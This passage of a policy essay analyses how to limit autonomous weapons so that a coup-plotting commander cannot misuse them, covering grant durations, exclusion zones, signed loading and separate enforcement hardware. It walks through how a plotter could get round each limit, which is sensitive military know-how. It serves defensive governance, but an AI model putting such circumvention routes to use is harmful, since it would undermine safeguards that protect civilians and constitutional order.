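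The remedy is to ban post-dated and overlapping grants. A drone should hold only one grant at a time, with each new grant replacing the old one. The 24 hours should run from the moment the colonel signs, not from the moment someone loads the grant. Otherwise he could sign 30 undated grants, store them on a memory stick and load one each day for a month. Under these rules, the drones have at most 24 hours of authority left when he loses his last willing signer. The rules depend on an accurate signing time, so he must not control the clock that supplies it.

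Kerberos permits post-dated tickets for jobs that run overnight, but it issues them marked as invalid. Once the start time has come, the user's computer has to return the ticket to the server for validation, and the server can refuse if someone has stolen the ticket in the meantime. A drone without a radio link can't have an authorization validated this way, so an outright ban on post-dated authorizations is safer.

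Some missions do need a delayed start. A crewless submarine may travel for five days before it reaches the place where it is supposed to fight, and a 24-hour grant signed in port would expire on the way. The designer can allow this with a separate maximum *w* on the delay between signing and start, in which case residual time for a single grant is at most

*R* = *w* + *D*

For the submarine this is 120 + 24 = 144 hours. Such an exception should name the vessel. If it covered every system in the force, the colonel's 40 drones would also get a five-day delay, which would be useful only in a plot.

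### A maximum number of systems at once

The cap so far applies to each drone separately, so the colonel can get around it by rotating his 40 drones. Fourteen days is 336 hours, and 336 ÷ 72 is about 4.7, so he divides the drones into five groups of eight and authorizes one group at a time for 72 hours. Each group then waits 288 hours for its next turn. No drone ever exceeds 72 hours in any 14 days, but the colonel can keep eight drones authorized indefinitely.

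The cap has to count any hour in which at least one of the colonel's drones is authorized. A cap on drone-hours would still allow continuous operation. For example, an allowance of 40 × 72 = 2,880 drone-hours per fortnight would let eight drones operate without a break, since they would use only 2,688.

Forethought proposed limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. In a grant system, that limit would be a maximum number of systems authorized at once. If the colonel had ten drones instead of 40 over his original circle, each would have to cover about 31 square kilometres instead of 8. The table adds the rules one by one. The middle columns are for the case where everyone obeys the colonel for 14 days, and the last column is for the case where he has just lost everyone who could sign or load a grant for him.

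| Rules that the colonel cannot change | Hours with at least one drone authorized | Most drones authorized at once | Time left after he loses his staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 40 | As long as he wrote |
| 24-hour maximum per grant | 336 | 40 | 24 hours for each grant in the stockpile |
| Also no post-dated or overlapping grants | 336 | 40 | Up to 24 hours |
| Also 72 hours in any 14 days for each drone | 336 | 40 for 72 hours, or 8 without a break | Up to 24 hours |
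| The 72 hours apply to the whole force | 72 | 40 | Up to 24 hours |
| Also at most ten drones at once | 72 | 10 | Up to 24 hours |

The last two rows are harder to enforce than the others. A drone can record its own past hours, but when it is out of contact it receives no information about what the other 39 are doing. Someone has to keep a shared count at the point where grants are loaded, and the drones must accept only grants included in that count. If the colonel's staff keep it, the whole-force cap and the limit of ten do little to constrain the colonel.

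### When the time runs out

What a drone does at expiry determines how much work a renewal takes. If it flies home to the colonel's charging station, his staff can load a new grant within minutes, but if it flies to another command's depot, he has to ask for it back. Landing where it is would be a poor choice in most wars because the enemy might capture the drone, though it would hinder a plotter who has lost control of the streets.

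Munitions can destroy themselves at expiry. The SLAM, a one-kilogram munition with timer settings of 4, 10 and 24 hours, comes in two models. *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations* explains that one explodes when the time is up and the other becomes inert. No army will destroy an expensive drone every time its limit expires. An affordable substitute might be a part in the weapon release that burns out at expiry, provided that only a depot can replace it.

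The deadline also needs a margin. A missile that a drone launches one minute before expiry may strike three minutes after expiry, so the software should subtract the missile's flight time from the deadline and block any later launch. The scatterable mines also have a margin. They start to self-destruct at 80% of the set time and should all have done so by 100%, but 2 to 5% fail. In a force of 40 drones, the same failure rate would leave one or two operating past their expiry time.

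International law on mines sets a second deadline in case a mine fails to destroy itself by the first. Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. A drone could have a similar backup, such as a separate timer with its own battery that cuts power to the weapon release whatever the main software does.

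The protocol is much weaker on remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. States must, as far as feasible, fit them with a mechanism that disables the mine once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was laid. This leaves the duration to whoever defines that purpose, much as the American directive leaves it to the commander's intentions. The anti-personnel rule sets a numerical time limit, which engineers must build into the mine before any commander receives it.

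### Who checks the limit

These systems work because the person who wants more time does not control the mechanism that enforces the limit. An artillery officer might like his mines to last three days, but the factory set the timer. An office worker would prefer never to log in again, but the server ends the session. Website owners and certificate issuers preferred long-lived certificates, but visitors' browsers rejected them.

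Apple's 398-day limit on certificates shows what happens when an issuer can change its own maximum. The limit applied only to issuers that Apple itself had put on the device's list of trusted issuers. A company that managed its staff's computers could add itself to the list and then issue certificates that lasted up to 825 days, Apple's older limit. This exception is reasonable, since the company was only deciding what its own computers would trust.

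The colonel is in the same position as the company as long as his own unit maintains the software that checks his grants. The protocol on mines has the same weakness at the level of states, because each state builds and inspects its own mines.

### Where to fix the number

A designer can put the maximum in a physical part, in software that the drone accepts only with a valid cryptographic signature, in a department's rules or in a statute. The speeds below are rough estimates.

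| Where the maximum is | Who can change it | How fast | What happens if the commander ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A factory or depot that can replace the part | Weeks to years for a whole fleet | The drones still stop |
| Signed software | Whoever holds the signing key | Hours, plus the time to load every drone | The drones still stop |
| Department rule | The secretary, or a deputy who can waive it | A day | The drones continue; subordinates may object |
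| Statute | Congress with the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | Usually months | The drones continue; courts may act later |

A maximum duration built into hardware is the hardest for the commander to change, but also the hardest to correct if it turns out to be wrong. A maximum set in signed software is easier to correct, but whoever holds the signing key can change it. If an office under the secretary of defense holds the key, the maximum can restrain colonels and generals but not the secretary.

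A statute formally restrains people at the top, but it cannot by itself stop a drone from attacking. Statute and software work best together. The law sets the maximum duration and names an office outside the military chain of command to hold the signing key, and the software enforces that maximum in the field. The manufacturer would be a poor choice of key holder, given the clause on companies in the presidential memorandum of June 2026.

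The design can also make it harder to raise a maximum than to lower it. For example, any commander in the chain could shorten the limit immediately, but an increase would take effect only after 30 days. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, lawmakers who vote to change their own pay must similarly wait until after the next House election for the change to take effect. A plotter who needed longer grants would have to request them a month in advance, which would give others time to question the request.

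### Waivers and the defense acts

Even a fixed maximum may acquire exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon for "urgent military need". The waiver covers approval of a type of weapon, so it does not lengthen any grant. But if the department put a 24-hour maximum in the same directive, commanders would probably ask for a similar waiver, and the official who decided would answer to the secretary.

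AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days after issuing one of these waivers, and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Thirty days is ten times as long as the 72-hour allowance, so the notice could arrive well after a plot had succeeded or failed. The committees also cannot block a waiver under this section, although they can hold hearings and write new law.

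Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, point out another gap: the department need not tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than predicted. They recommend updates for extended waivers and regular reports on those with no end date. In effect, a waiver is a grant that its issuer can renew without telling anyone outside the department.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 could put more of the policy into law, but they were still unfinished in the autumn. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) records that a motion to take up the Senate's version was withdrawn on 23 July. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. On 22 October, the Center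 for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules.

The House committee's version would require the department to update its policy within a year and set procedures to identify which commanders authorize, supervise and end a use of force. Those procedures would help fill in the table of powers, but the committee's version sets no maximum duration.

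The Senate committee's text is more detailed and, according to Arms Control Today, largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write the directive's sentence on time and area into law almost word for word, including the phrase about the intentions of commanders and operators. A later secretary could then no longer delete the sentence by signing a revised directive, but the sentence would still set no maximum duration.

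Their bill does contain two limits that a commander could not set for himself. Approval of a weapon type would expire after three years, and the department would have to review it again. The second limit applies to weapons that no human operator monitors continuously. The secretary could exempt one from the bill's main requirements only after a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would also have to notify the defense committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Unlike section 1061, this gives people outside the department a veto in advance. Courts may strike down this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law.

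The bill also has a wartime exception. An under secretary could waive an updated legal review for more than a year if the weapon were going to a real conflict or if there were a "compelling national interest". A plotter in office could easily claim such an interest.

The permission to issue grants should lapse unless Congress renews it, but the limit on their duration should not. There is a good argument against writing exact hours into a statute, since a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, as Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would lapse after a year or two unless Congress renewed them. That is sensible for ordinary safety rules, but a possible plotter could escape a limit by keeping Congress from acting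 until it lapsed. If the permission to issue grants lapsed every two years instead, a deadlocked Congress would leave the drones without authority.

### A unit disarmed in mid-battle

Soldiers have a serious objection to these limits. If the enemy jams a unit's links for 30 hours and the maximum is 24, the unit's drones stop attacking six hours before the links return, possibly while the enemy is advancing. The enemy may also learn the maximum and wait for the drones to stop. A cap of 72 hours in 14 days is worse, since it would leave a force at war idle for 11 of every 14 days. No general could accept that cap, and a country that applied it to its whole army to prevent a coup might lose a war.

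Armies accept hard time limits when the limits also help them. *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations* presents self-destruction as an advantage because a commander can counterattack across the ground once his own mines are gone. But he can also lay new mines, whereas a unit that is cut off cannot get a new grant for its drones.

The limits apply only to attacks that a drone selects for itself. While the link works, a human operator can still choose a target and fire, and time spent under the operator's control need not count toward the maximum duration. This exemption reduces safety only slightly, because a plotter who relies on it needs an operator for each attack, and any operator may refuse.

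A drone might also keep a defensive role after expiry, such as shooting down missiles aimed at the unit it protects. Coons and Reed similarly exempt operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks and aim only at equipment. Software may not always distinguish a missile battery from an apartment block next to it, so in this role the drone should target only objects in flight.

For longer blackouts, the designer can build in a small reserve, as the makers of MOPMS did. If a commander may extend a grant by *x* hours up to *k* times without asking anyone, residual time for that grant rises to

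*R* = *D* + *kx*

One 12-hour extension raises the limit from 24 to 36 hours and would have kept the jammed unit's drones in action for all 30 hours. The extra hours should count toward the cumulative cap, and the commander's reserve should be refilled only after someone outside the command has seen why he used it. A commander can also stagger his grants so that ten drones reach their limit every six hours and he never loses all 40 at once.

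None of these measures makes a 72-hour cap workable in a long war. Either the cap must be far higher abroad than at home, which requires a boundary that the commander cannot move, or someone must be able to raise the cap when a war starts. If the secretary or the president can raise it alone, the cap restrains only the officers below them.

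## Fix the areas that the commander cannot open

The strait and the colonel's circle were *mission geofences*, which a commander draws for one operation and can redraw for the next. A cap that is higher abroad than at home needs a *fixed boundary*, which someone other than the commander draws. This boundary stays in the weapon from one grant to the next and overrides whatever area the grant allows.

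If *A* is the area in the grant and *Z* is the area that the fixed boundary closes, the weapon may attack only targets in

*A* \ *Z*

which means the part of *A* that lies outside *Z*. The colonel can make *A* as large as he likes without reopening any of *Z*. When *Z* is part of the country's own territory, it is a *home exclusion zone*.

### Why the capital needs its own boundary

Coup plotters usually have to control a few places in the capital, such as the head of government's residence, parliament, the defense ministry and the main broadcaster, and keep nearby troops from intervening. Time limits protect these places poorly, since a coup may be over before a 24-hour grant expires. A home exclusion zone applies from the first minute, so residual time inside it is zero for every weapon that carries the zone, however long the grants last.

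Suppose the center of the capital is 20 km from the colonel's base and the zone is a circle around it with a radius of 8 km. When he widens his own circle from a radius of 10 km to 30 km, the whole zone falls inside it. The zone removes 201 of the 2,827 square kilometres in his circle, about 7%, but that area contains the buildings he needs. An honest commander loses the same area but will rarely need it, unless an enemy army reaches the capital.

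### Who draws the zone and where the weapon stores it

The legislature could list the coordinates in a statute, or it could specify which places to protect and leave the surveying to the office that holds the signing key outside the military chain of command.

How much territory a country should close depends on where it expects to fight. The United States could probably close all of its territory to autonomous attacks on ground targets, since it doesn't expect a land war there. Ukraine could not, because it is fighting mostly on its own soil. Even a closed zone around Kyiv would have limited the city's defense in early 2022, when Russian troops reached the suburbs. A country in that position might close only the government district and a list of other sites, and it would still need a way to open them during an invasion.

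The zone should be stored in the weapon's signed software, separate from the grant, so that loading a new grant cannot overwrite it. If it exists only in the planning software at headquarters, it restrains only the people who plan their attacks with that software. As with a mission geofence, the target's position matters as well as the weapon's, so a drone stationed in the capital could still attack ships off the coast. The check depends on accurate position data, which someone may be able to falsify.

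The zone also needs a margin. A missile that takes three minutes to reach a car travelling at 60 km/h may follow it for 3 km, so an attack that starts outside the zone could end inside it. Either the software must block launches at moving targets within 3 km of the boundary, or the missile must break off its attack when it reaches the boundary.

The zone should cover every system that can select and attack ground targets by itself, including missiles on ships and drones bought abroad. It should probably also cover armed drones that an operator controls, even if the time limits exempt them. An army has few lawful reasons to fire from a drone in its own capital, so closing the zone to these drones would block few lawful strikes.

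### Limits that suppliers set on Ukraine's weapons

No country is known to have fitted its own weapons with a home exclusion zone. The closest cases are weapons and services whose suppliers limited where the user could strike.

In 2022 the United States sent Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government had modified the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 186 miles (300 km). The rockets Ukraine did receive reach about 43 miles (70 km). According to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, American officials had refused to send ATACMS because Ukraine might use it against targets deep inside Russia.

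Nobody has officially confirmed the modification. The Pentagon declined to say whether it had altered the launchers or whether it could, according to Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn't fire long-range missiles*. A Ukrainian military official doubted on technical grounds that anyone could make a HIMARS unable to fire the missile. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Task & Purpose that such a change would make no difference because Ukraine had no ATACMS. He guessed that there was a different restriction, a "no-fire zone over all of Russia" in the devices that load target coordinates into rockets and shells. Such a zone would be a fixed boundary much like a home exclusion zone.

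If either restriction existed, it applied to every Ukrainian from the gunner to the president, because none of them could give orders to the Pentagon. It did not restrain the American government, which later supplied the missiles itself. Baldor (2023) reported in *Ukraine uses U.S.-provided long-range ATACMS missiles against Russian forces* that Ukraine first fired them in October 2023. The Kyiv Independent notes that another launcher, the M270, can also fire them, so their use does not prove that anyone changed the HIMARS back. By November 2024 Washington had also dropped its objection to targets in Russia. Russia's Defense Ministry then said Ukraine had fired six of the missiles across the border (Michigan Public, 2024).

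The limits on Starlink are better documented, though the parties dispute much of what happened. Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which controls where it works. Many Ukrainian drones use it to stay in contact with their operators.

The best-known incident took place near Crimea in 2022, when Ukrainian naval drones lost their connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet. CNN and the Washington Post first reported that Musk had ordered the service turned off. According to Snopes (2023), Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, the source of the story, later corrected himself and wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage extended to Crimea. They asked Musk to enable it, and he refused because he feared a major war. In August, The Irish Times (2026) carried a Financial Times article that repeated the original claim that he had cut off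 access.

Musk later added that US sanctions had barred him from providing the service in Crimea, but Snopes could not confirm this with the Treasury. He also said he would have enabled it if President Biden had directed him to, so by his account the American president could have had the restriction on Ukraine's armed forces lifted.

A second allegation about 2022 is more serious. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut existing coverage near Beryslav, in Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The report relied on three unnamed people, according to Zadorozhnyy's summary in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. A Ukrainian military source blamed the outage for a failed encirclement of Russian troops. SpaceX did not publicly confirm the incident, and Musk had written earlier in 2025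 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals.

Ukraine has also asked for restrictions. In early 2026 Russian forces were flying drones with unauthorized Starlink terminals, and Musk blocked them after a direct request from Ukraine's defense minister. The Record cites a report that the measures included a speed limit of about 75 km/h, which is too slow for most Russian strike drones. Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that Russian attacks quickly weakened.

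By summer Ukraine wanted the boundary moved outward. At a meeting in July, President Zelensky asked President Trump to speak to Musk about allowing Starlink drones to fly up to 200 km into Russia and hit missile launchers there. People at the meeting described Trump as non-committal. The Financial Times reported on 30 August that Musk was open to the idea if the White House approved. But *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy, 2026) cites three sources who said he remained against it.

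In October 2026 Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. Who imposed this limit was still in dispute on 2 December, according to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026). Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled civilian Starlink to stop its use in attacks, but said the US government controlled Starshield, according to *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (ABC News, 2026). Trump denied having made the decision. SpaceX told Kyiv that it had imposed no restriction and blamed a technical issue. Officials said the limit ended on 24 October, but two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that it was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

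These cases show that someone outside an army can limit where it fights, and that its commanders may be unable to remove the limit. But a satellite network would be the wrong place to enforce a home exclusion zone, because cutting the link stops a drone that needs an operator but not an autonomous weapon built to continue without one.

A country that imports its drones could ask the foreign supplier to draw the zone and hold the key, since a plotter in the importing government cannot dismiss the supplier. This carries a serious risk, because the supplier could also weaken the country's defenses in a war. Ukraine has spent two months trying to find out who weakened its defenses. Any law that creates a zone should therefore name the office that draws it and require that office to publish each change.

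### How DJI removed its own no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its customers away from airports, prisons and government buildings. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law in 2015 that would have required geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled, as Leswing (2015) reported, so the boundaries remained the manufacturer's choice.

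On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing the no-fly zones in most of its American drones with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert and decides whether to fly on. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier (DJI, 2025). The change also reached drones already in use, whose owners received the new map by pressing "Update" in the flight app.

DJI had reasonable grounds for the change. It argued that regulators had declined for more than a decade to require geofencing, and that they hold the pilot responsible for a safe flight. Its maps also did not always match the official ones. Still, pilots no longer faced a working barrier at airports and prisons because one company changed its policy, and nobody else had the power to keep the barrier in place.

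A home exclusion zone would be just as easy to remove if the office that drew it could shrink it without anyone else's approval. The legislature can reserve that power for itself, and the weapons can wait 30 days before applying a smaller zone, as they do for a longer maximum duration. The signing office would still have to be honest, since it could issue software without the delay.

### Yemen and Somalia in 2017

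Political leaders can widen an area as easily as a company can. In 2013 President Obama issued guidance on strikes against suspected terrorists outside what the government called "areas of active hostilities". Human Rights Watch (2017) describes the guidance as requiring that the target pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Each strike also went through an elaborate White House approval process. Commanders had more freedom inside the areas of active hostilities, so where the government drew the boundaries affected how tightly strikes were controlled.

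President Trump extended them to Yemen in late January 2017, within days of taking office. The decision covered parts of three provinces, according to Daily Sabah (2017). Just Security quotes a news report in which several officials said that he approved both the extension and a raid on an al-Qaeda compound at a dinner. The generals of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, could then authorize strikes in those areas without going through the White House.

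On 29 March he did the same for parts of Somalia, excluding the capital, Mogadishu. The Pentagon said he had approved a request for more "precision fires" in support of African Union and Somali forces. Good Morning America cited a US official who gave the duration as 180 days, but Voice of America quoted two defense officials who said "at least 180 days". Only the first version would set an expiry time, because "at least 180 days" is a minimum.

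More strikes followed. In late April The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2017) counted almost one a day in Yemen. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, later found that most of the 126 strikes there since Trump's inauguration came after news of the designation. In Somalia the rate doubled from 14 a year under Obama, and Airwars attributes this partly to the new rules. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because Obama was already escalating in response to attacks by al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the strikes targeted.

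General Thomas Waldhauser, who ran US operations in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would still require near-certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, Airwars reported. He no longer had to keep this limit, and he or a successor could have dropped it.

The 180 days ended on 25 September. A month later the New York Times reported that Trump had recently approved new rules that dismantled much of the 2013 guidance. The expiry date did little to restrain him, because he could open an area, keep it open longer and rewrite the rules that applied everywhere else, all without needing Congress's consent. If the president can open a home exclusion zone in the same way, the zone restrains only the officers below him.

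### Air defense has to work at home

The strongest objection to a home exclusion zone is that some autonomous weapons are needed most in the places where it would forbid them. Ukraine's prime minister said in November 2026 that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, twelve times as many as in August. Many fly at cities and power stations, and defenders have little time to shoot each one down. A zone that kept air defenses from firing over the capital would leave the city open to attack.

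The Starshield limit gives some idea of the harm such a restriction can do. Ukrainian pilots use the service to steer interceptor drones, which destroy attacking drones by ramming them. Because the connection fails above 160 km/h, the interceptors cannot catch jet-powered models. Cook reports that Zelensky blames the limit for successful attacks on electrical substations. Zelensky has an obvious interest in getting the limit lifted, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

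A designer has at least three ways to let air defenses work, and they leave a plotter with different options.

| Rule | What may attack inside the zone | Cost in a real war | What a plotter could still do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt air defense | Any covered system, but only against targets in flight | Low | Shoot down his opponents' aircraft |
| Open the zone by outside approval | Strike systems, for a limited time and area | Delay while the approver decides | Attack the ground if he deceives or pressures the approver |
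| Keep strike systems separate | Only interceptors that cannot attack the ground | Two kinds of drone to buy and maintain | Shoot down his opponents' aircraft |

The easiest rule is to exempt air defense, but an interceptor that can ram a drone can also ram a car, so the exemption relies on software to detect whether a target is flying. The software could block attacks on anything below, say, 50 metres, although some incoming drones will then get through in the last seconds of their dive.

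The exemption should also be narrower than "aircraft and missiles". A plotter who could shoot down anything in flight could keep loyal pilots and helicopter-borne troops away from the capital, or destroy the president's plane. Weapons could fire autonomously only at missiles and uncrewed aircraft, with an operator approving each attack on a crewed one. A force can usually spare an operator for this, because crewed bombers arrive in far smaller numbers than drones. Some mistakes will remain, since a light aircraft and a large drone can look alike on radar.

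Outside approval works for an invasion, when the army needs to use its strike drones at home for days or weeks, but it is too slow for a missile that will land in four minutes. DJI's old system had the same problem in peacetime. A pilot could get automatic clearance from the aviation authority at once, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the zone. DJI conceded that this was hardest on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

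The approver can avoid some of the delay by deciding early. If an invasion looks likely, the approver could open named districts for 72 hours and have the permission loaded before the drones take off, since they may be out of contact later. The districts would close again without a signal, just as a grant expires without one. The 72 hours must be a maximum, unlike the "at least 180 days" in Somalia, and the commander must not be able to replace the approver.

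Keeping strike systems separate from interceptors gives the strongest protection, because the interceptors would lack the warhead and sensors needed to attack buildings or vehicles. An interceptor with a small charge could still kill someone, but forty of them could not damage a city as badly as forty strike drones could. This rule suits a rich country that is unlikely to fight on its own soil. A country under attack will want every drone to be able to both intercept and strike, and may have to rely on the exemption.

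Most countries would probably do best to let specialized interceptors work everywhere and to bar strike systems from the zone unless an outside approver opens it. The 72-hour cap could then apply in full only to the parts of the home country outside the zone.

### Forces that the zone does not restrain

A drone's geofence won't stop a plotter from sending loyal tank crews to parliament. But it forces him to rely on those crews, who can refuse, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024.

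The colonel can also use his drones from outside the zone. The circle around the capital is about 50 km around, so his 40 drones could ring it at 1.3 km intervals and attack vehicles on the roads in and out. He might threaten another city until parliament gives in. The troops most likely to resist him may be based well outside the capital. A legislature that draws a small zone should therefore include those troops' bases, the main power stations and the approach roads. Closing the whole country avoids most of these problems, so a state that can do so has good reason to.

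Finally, the zone restricts only weapons that have it built in. An army may own thousands of older drones, and a workshop can attach explosives to a consumer model. Allied forces and private contractors bring their own drones. The law could forbid units to keep autonomous strike weapons without the zone, but inspectors would have to find them, and a plotter needs only enough to hold a few buildings for a few days.

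## Load the limits so that any change is prevented or shows

A fixed maximum or a home exclusion zone restrains the colonel only if his drones carry the limit as approved. A statute may set the maximum at 24 hours, but if his staff can enter 240 without anyone noticing, the drones will attack for ten days. Several people handle a limit after the legislature votes on it and before it reaches the drones, and any of them might change it.

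### From the written grant to the drone

Suppose the colonel wants a 24-hour grant for his 40 drones. His staff write a small file that lists the drones, the expiry time, the area and the other conditions. An officer in another command reads and approves the file. The colonel and the officer then both sign it digitally.

A digital signature relies on a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Changing "24" to "240" gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file that matches the first. The signer also has two linked keys. He keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the fingerprint, and anyone with the public key can check the result:

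signature = Sign(private key, *H*(grant))

Verify(public key, *H*(grant), signature) = yes or no

Nobody can sign with the public key, so a drone can carry it without giving its ground crew the power to write grants.

A depot technician loads the signed file into each drone. The drone checks both signatures, compares the grant with its fixed maximum and home exclusion zone, and checks a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old grant. If any check fails, the drone rejects the grant. An office outside the armed forces keeps a log of every grant.

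| Step | Who does it | What that person could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Write and sign | The colonel | Ask for too much |
| Approve and sign | An officer in another command | Block a good grant |
| Enter | A technician at the depot | Delay or withhold a grant |
| Maintain the software that checks | The office that holds the signing key | Remove the checks |
| Log | An office outside the armed forces | Leave out a grant, unless others keep copies |

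In the colonel's original arrangement, anyone who loaded a grant could also change it. Now the technician can only load what two officers signed or load nothing. The power to change a grant has moved to the people who hold the keys, so requiring a second signature helps only if that signer does not answer to the plotter.

The approving officer should read the grant on his own equipment. If he relied on the colonel's screen, the staff could show him 24 hours and have him sign 240. He can also overlook a wrong number, and the signatures on it will still be valid.

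### Changes that fail and changes that show

*Tamper resistance* makes an unauthorized change fail, as when a drone rejects an altered grant. *Tamper evidence* lets the change take effect but leaves a sign that someone can discover, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. *Tamper-evident loading* means entering limits so that a later or unauthorized change can be detected.

Suppose the colonel's staff alter a grant from 24 hours to 240 at 06:00 on Monday. Resistant drones reject it. If the drones are only tamper-evident, an inspector may find the change at 06:00 on Tuesday, when the grant still has 216 hours to run. What happens next depends on who can stop the drones. If discovery takes *d* hours, stopping them takes another *a* hours, and the altered grant lasts *L* hours, the drones can attack for

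min(*L*, *d* + *a*)

If another command owns the charging stations and can shut them down within 12 hours, the colonel gets 24 + 12 = 36 hours. If he controls the stations himself, he gets all 240 hours, and the inspector knows only when they will end.

A broken seal can reveal a violation without stopping it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and it expelled the inspectors within days. The agency knew at once that something was wrong, but nobody made North Korea stop, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

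Resistance also has a weakness, because engineers usually design anti-tamper parts with a captured weapon in mind. An enemy who captures one drone has no manuals and no spare to practise on, while the colonel has 40 drones, trained technicians and years to work on them. A designer should assume that he could eventually defeat these parts, so the drones need both resistance to delay him and evidence of tampering that reaches someone who can act before he succeeds.

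### A separate computer that enforces the boundary

If the program that picks targets also checks the limits, anyone who improves that program can weaken the limits. Checking the limits on a separate computer avoids this, and two civilian safety systems show how that can work.

A rocket that veers off course could fall on a town, so for decades an officer on the ground watched each American launch and could destroy the rocket by radio. American rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system that makes this decision on board. SpaceX first relied on one in February 2017. Before launch, engineers load rules about where the rocket may fly and where its debris could land. During the flight, the system calculates the rocket's position and speed, compares them with the rules, and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one. It doesn't need authorization from the guidance computer or a radio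 link to the ground.

The launch company cannot approve its own rules. Range safety officials, who protect the people around the launch site, must accept them first. A manual from Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force responsible for these launch ranges, sets out which approvals are required and who may waive them. A company that has spent years on a rocket might prefer generous boundaries, but the officials gain nothing from them.

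The officials belong to a military service, though, and so do the people who can grant waivers. The arrangement guards well against a faulty engine or an optimistic company, but it may not guard against a disloyal general who commands both the safety office and the launch crew. The mechanism can also fail even when the right rules are loaded. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

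NASA built a similar device for small drones, called Safeguard. Commercial drones typically run the geofence on the same processor as the autopilot, as Young, Dill and colleagues explain in *SAFEGUARD*, so one fault can disable both. Safeguard is a separate unit that tracks the drone's position independently of the autopilot. Its user draws a hard boundary that the drone must never cross, and the unit calculates two lines in front of it. If the drone could travel at most *ε* metres after someone cut its power, the lines lie at

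terminate line: *ε* from the hard boundary

warning line: *ρε* from the hard boundary, with *ρ* > 1

Both lines move further from the boundary as the drone speeds up. At the warning line, Safeguard alerts the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. If the drone reaches the terminate line anyway, Safeguard treats this as an autopilot failure and triggers a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a switch that cuts power to the motors.

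The core of the software only has to decide whether a point lies inside a polygon. It uses two different methods, which the researchers verified by mathematical proof and simulation. They developed the software to the standard NASA applies to mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft. Such thorough checking would be much harder for a large targeting program that changes every month.

In one series of flight tests, a drone repeatedly crossed the same boundary with Safeguard disconnected from the controls. Safeguard detected every crossing and raised no false alarms. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew along a road at 8 metres per second towards an intersection that the researchers had closed. It turned back at the warning line three times. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the intersection. Ancel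 (2024) describes later NASA tests over urban terrain, in which the safety functions still ran independently of the autopilot.

The Safeguard prototype is independent of the autopilot but not of the person in charge, because the operator loads its boundaries. Young and colleagues suggest that a traffic-management service might load them in future. If the colonel's staff loaded them, Safeguard would very reliably keep his drones inside whatever area he chose.

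An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes a similar separation for AI weapons. A mechanism outside the AI model would decide whether the weapon may act, and the weapon would abort if authorization did not arrive in time. Ideally, the mechanism would include hardware the model does not control. This would help against an enemy who tricks the model. But the article's purpose is to make the weapon follow the commander's authority, so the mechanism would also enforce whatever authorization a plotting commander granted.

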